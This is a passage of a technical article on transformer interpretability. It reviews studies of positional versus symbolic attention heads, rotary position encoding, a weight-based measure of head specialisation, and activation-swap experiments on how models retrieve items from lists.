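A retrieval head with one pair has to separate 16 symbols by their angles, which leaves 0.39 radians between neighbours. The pair rotates by 0.024 radians per token, or 0.76 radians over 32 tokens. This is nearly twice the gap between neighbours, so distance can make one symbol look like another. Real heads have dozens of pairs, which gives them much more room to keep symbols apart.

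When the frequency is too low for the index task, accuracy drops most for items in the middle of the list, because an item at either end has neighbors with similar scores on only one side. If the rotation covers half a turn over 33 tokens and the vectors have length 1, the target's attention weight is about 0.063 at either end and 0.042 in the middle. In the retrieval task, frequencies that are too high instead make accuracy best in the middle.

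A third task requires both abilities. A symbol appears more than once, each time with a different number, and the model has to output the number from its last occurrence. Models with one frequency failed, but a model with one unrotated pair of dimensions and one slowly rotating pair succeeded. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple head that solves this task can't be purely positional or purely symbolic.

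### How the two kinds emerge in training

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (May 2026), Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues tracked the two scores through training. They trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer on each of two tasks, using 432,000 texts of 17 tokens. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to jump back. If the token there is also a number, another jump is needed. The answer is the letter reached after one to four jumps. In the letter task, a token such as "FG" points to the earlier token that begins with G, and the chain ends at a token such as "C2".

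At the start of training, both scores are high because random weights produce nearly even attention. The heads then become pure, with one score high and the other low, and accuracy reaches its maximum only after this. The number model develops positional heads one after another, and it learns one-jump problems first, then two, three and four jumps. The letter model learns all four kinds at about the same time. Every problem needs the head in the letter model's last layer, which becomes symbolic last.

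In the number model, positional heads count back and copy the token they reach if it is a letter, and symbolic heads in later layers pass the answer along. That model's first four layers have average frequencies of 0.87 to 1 radian per token, while the last seven stay below 0.006. In the letter model, every layer after the first averages below 0.012. The timing links pure heads to accuracy, but it doesn't show that purity causes the improvement, because there is only one model per task and no experiment that stops a head from specialising.

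### Longer inputs

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the texts by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer, which kept that part at the same distance from the end. The letter model remained above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens. The number model barely worked beyond its training length.

One possible explanation for the difference between positional and content heads is the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores. For a positional head with one frequency and vectors of length 1, the gap in a text of $n$ tokens is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, because some multiple of the rotation angle must come close to a whole number of full turns. The bound is 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. This limit does not apply to a head that matches content without rotation.

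The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the lengths. The letter model's second layer has an average frequency of 0.0027 radians per token, and its eight letters are 0.785 radians apart in the construction. A single pair rotating at that frequency would confuse neighbouring letters at about 290 tokens. The model still works at 850 tokens, so it must be using more than this construction.

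The number model's failure also contrasts with the success of the rotary model in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, which copied perfectly at 48 tokens after training on at most 16. Training may explain the difference. The copying model was trained to give an answer at every position, whereas the number model was trained to give one only at the end of texts with exactly 17 tokens, so it could learn to rely on that length.

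A third experiment gave one-jump versions of the tasks to commercial models with reasoning switched off. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Tokens before the query | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
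| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

The comparison favours the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at length 16. That rule excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer lists also make the number task harder in another way, because the model can be asked to count back further. The results show that the models count places poorly, but not whether rotary encoding is the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published these models' position encodings.

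### Predicting a head's role from its weights

The swap test requires running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, instead measures how much rotation changes a head's query–key matrix:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(r)-I)\,W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}, \qquad D=\{1,2,4,8,\dots\},$$

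with distances up to the context length. The norm squares and adds all entries of a matrix. For one pair of coordinates with frequency $\theta$, if its two rows of query weights are perpendicular and equally long, the ratio is $2-2\cos(r\theta)$. It averages about 2 over many distances for a fast pair, but is only 0.01 at distance 1,024 for a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token. A low $\rho$ therefore mostly means that a head's weight lies in slow pairs.

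Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head on repeated random strings:

| Model | Rank correlation with induction | The ten strongest induction heads all lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

Induction heads match content, so low values of $\rho$ are expected. But $\rho$ only narrows the search for them, since the lowest 30% in Mistral 7B is about 300 of 1,024 heads. Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of what a head can do with rotation, since a head with a high value may still ignore position on a given text. A head with $\rho = 0$ could still use position information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

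Bento also applied YaRN, a method that rescales rotary frequencies for longer texts, to Mistral 7B. Applying it to all heads raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. Changing any half of the heads might do less damage than changing all of them, and the experiment didn't include a random half for comparison.

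Such rules may not carry over to other encodings. Li scored heads with another measure based on query and key weights. The strongest previous-token heads typically rank in the top fifth of their model by that measure with RoPE, but in the bottom quarter with learned vectors or ALiBi.

### Finding an item by place, key or pointer

A model may use many heads at once to answer "What does Tim love?" from a list of people and foods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three ways the model could find the answer, "tea". The positional mechanism uses the place of Tim's sentence in the list. The lexical mechanism retrieves the food stored with "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

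To separate them, they run the model on two prompts and copy the last token's residual stream from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Sentence 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Sentence 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Sentence 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
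| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The copied vector comes from a question about Ann, whose sentence is second and whose food is pie. If the vector encodes the position of Ann's sentence, the model now answers "jam", the food in the first prompt's second sentence. If it encodes the name "Ann", the answer is "ale". If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer is "pie". If the copy has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

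The model could also answer "pie" because the copied vector already contained that answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues check this with second prompts whose answer doesn't occur in the first. A pointer then has nothing to point to, so if the model still gives that answer, it had already retrieved the answer by the layer where the vector was copied.

With 20 sentences, the positional mechanism dominates in Gemma 2 2B when the copied place is near the start or end of the list. For places in the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers follow the name or the pointer, and the rest cluster around the indicated place, as if the model represented it only roughly. This resembles the drop in the middle that Urrutia found for a positional head whose frequency is too low, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

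The causal mask affects whether the model uses a name or a pointer. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the vector at "Tim" can't contain it. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" through a copy of "tea" stored there, and it uses the pointer instead.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three mechanisms reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

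### Changing the position encoding

All nine models use RoPE in every layer. In September 2026, Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same test to 22 instruction-tuned models, nine of which vary the encoding between layers. They used lists of 20 groups and 1,000 prompts for each of 29 tasks. Their positional ratio is $P/(L+R)$, the number of positional answers divided by the lexical and reflexive answers together. These are some of the results:

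| Model | Encoding | Positional, % | Lexical or reflexive, % | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 46.0 | 24.8 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RoPE | 28.8 | 27.5 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RoPE | 24.1 | 40.5 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global ones | 21.8 | 41.3 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | RoPE in three of four layers, NoPE in the rest | 18.6 | 38.0 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | RoPE with a different base in local and global layers | 20.9 | 62.2 | 0.34 |
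| Gemma 4 2B | RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global ones | 17.1 | 61.1 | 0.28 |

Averaged over tasks, the ratio is at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in every mixed model, but this separation doesn't hold on every task. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that RoPE models rely primarily on place. Place is the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models, but the other two together outnumber it in nine of them.

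The ratio also leaves out answers that fit none of the mechanisms, which make up between 6.5% and 43% of all answers. In Gur-Arieh's experiments, such answers clustered near the indicated place, so some probably reflect imprecise selection by position. If we counted them all as positional, SmolLM3 would have a ratio of 1.56 and Gemma 2 9B, a RoPE model, only 1.25. The mixed models would still have a lower ratio on average, but the two groups would overlap.

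#### A controlled comparison

The 22 models differ in much besides their encoding. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also tested three published 665-million-parameter models with the same training settings. One uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second restricts half of its layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows but uses RoPE only in the windowed layers. These are the results after training on 100 billion tokens in texts of up to 16,000:

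| | RoPE | RoPE with windows | RoPE only in windowed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional ratio, one task | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe for place in the list, % | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Probe for the paired object, % | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Finding one of four different keys, % | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Finding one of four keys that share half their words, % | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Returning all values stored under one key, % | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |

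Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers halves the ratio, while adding windows alone doesn't lower it. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the ratio was 0.26 with RoPE and no windows, 0.27 with windows added, and 0.13 with RoPE also removed from the full-attention layers. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that without RoPE in those layers, a model has trouble locating each item in the whole list and relies more on content. The probe results are consistent with this, since an item's place becomes harder to read while its paired object remains easy to read.

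The explanation doesn't cover all the larger models. Gemma 3 keeps RoPE in every layer but has ratios of only 0.34 to 0.48. Its full-attention layers use a base of 1 million, but Qwen2.5 uses the same base and has the highest ratios of all, so something else about Gemma 3 must contribute to its low ratios. In Command R7B, the local layers attend to 4,096 tokens, enough to cover a list of 20 short sentences. Any difficulty with position would therefore have to come from training on longer texts.

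The ratio is also only partly linked to behaviour. The model with RoPE and windows has the highest ratio of the three but is worse than plain RoPE at telling keys apart. At 32,000 tokens, many of the errors from the model with RoPE and windows are repetitive text containing none of the stored values, whereas the third model mostly returns the value of a wrong key.

### Place in a list and position in the text

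"Positional" has different meanings in these studies. A previous-token head responds to distance in tokens. Gur-Arieh's positional mechanism responds to place in a list, such as the second sentence, which stays the same if every sentence doubles in length. But in prompts made from a fixed template, the second sentence always starts at nearly the same token, so the basic swap can't distinguish list place from token position. Enouen and Galhotra's probe has the same limitation, since token position alone would nearly determine an item's place in their lists. Adding filler sentences to only one of the two prompts in the swap would separate list place from token position.

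Retrieval by position also begins with a search by content, because the model has to find "Ann" before it can determine that Ann's sentence is second. The swap experiment shows what information the last token holds just before retrieval, but not how the model obtained it.

Whether a head is classified as positional or symbolic can depend on where the experimenter makes the swap. Suppose an early layer marks the third item as "third", and a later head attends to the item with that mark. If we swap sentences in the prompt, as Urrutia did in trained models, the early layer marks whatever now comes third, and the later head appears positional. If we instead swap the vectors just before they enter the later head, the mark moves with its vector, and the same head appears symbolic. By the formal definition, every NoPE head is symbolic, although NoPE models can represent position.

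Many useful heads depend on both position and content. Gemma's apostrophe head requires a certain token at a certain distance, and in Gemma 2 2B, head 0 of layer 12 combines slow rotary pairs that behave symbolically with faster pairs that behave positionally. If a head's score is a sum $f(x)+g(j)$ and both parts vary, swapping two tokens changes the score at a given position and also the score for a given token. The positional and symbolic scores then show roughly which part dominates on that text, but they don't classify the head as one kind or the other.
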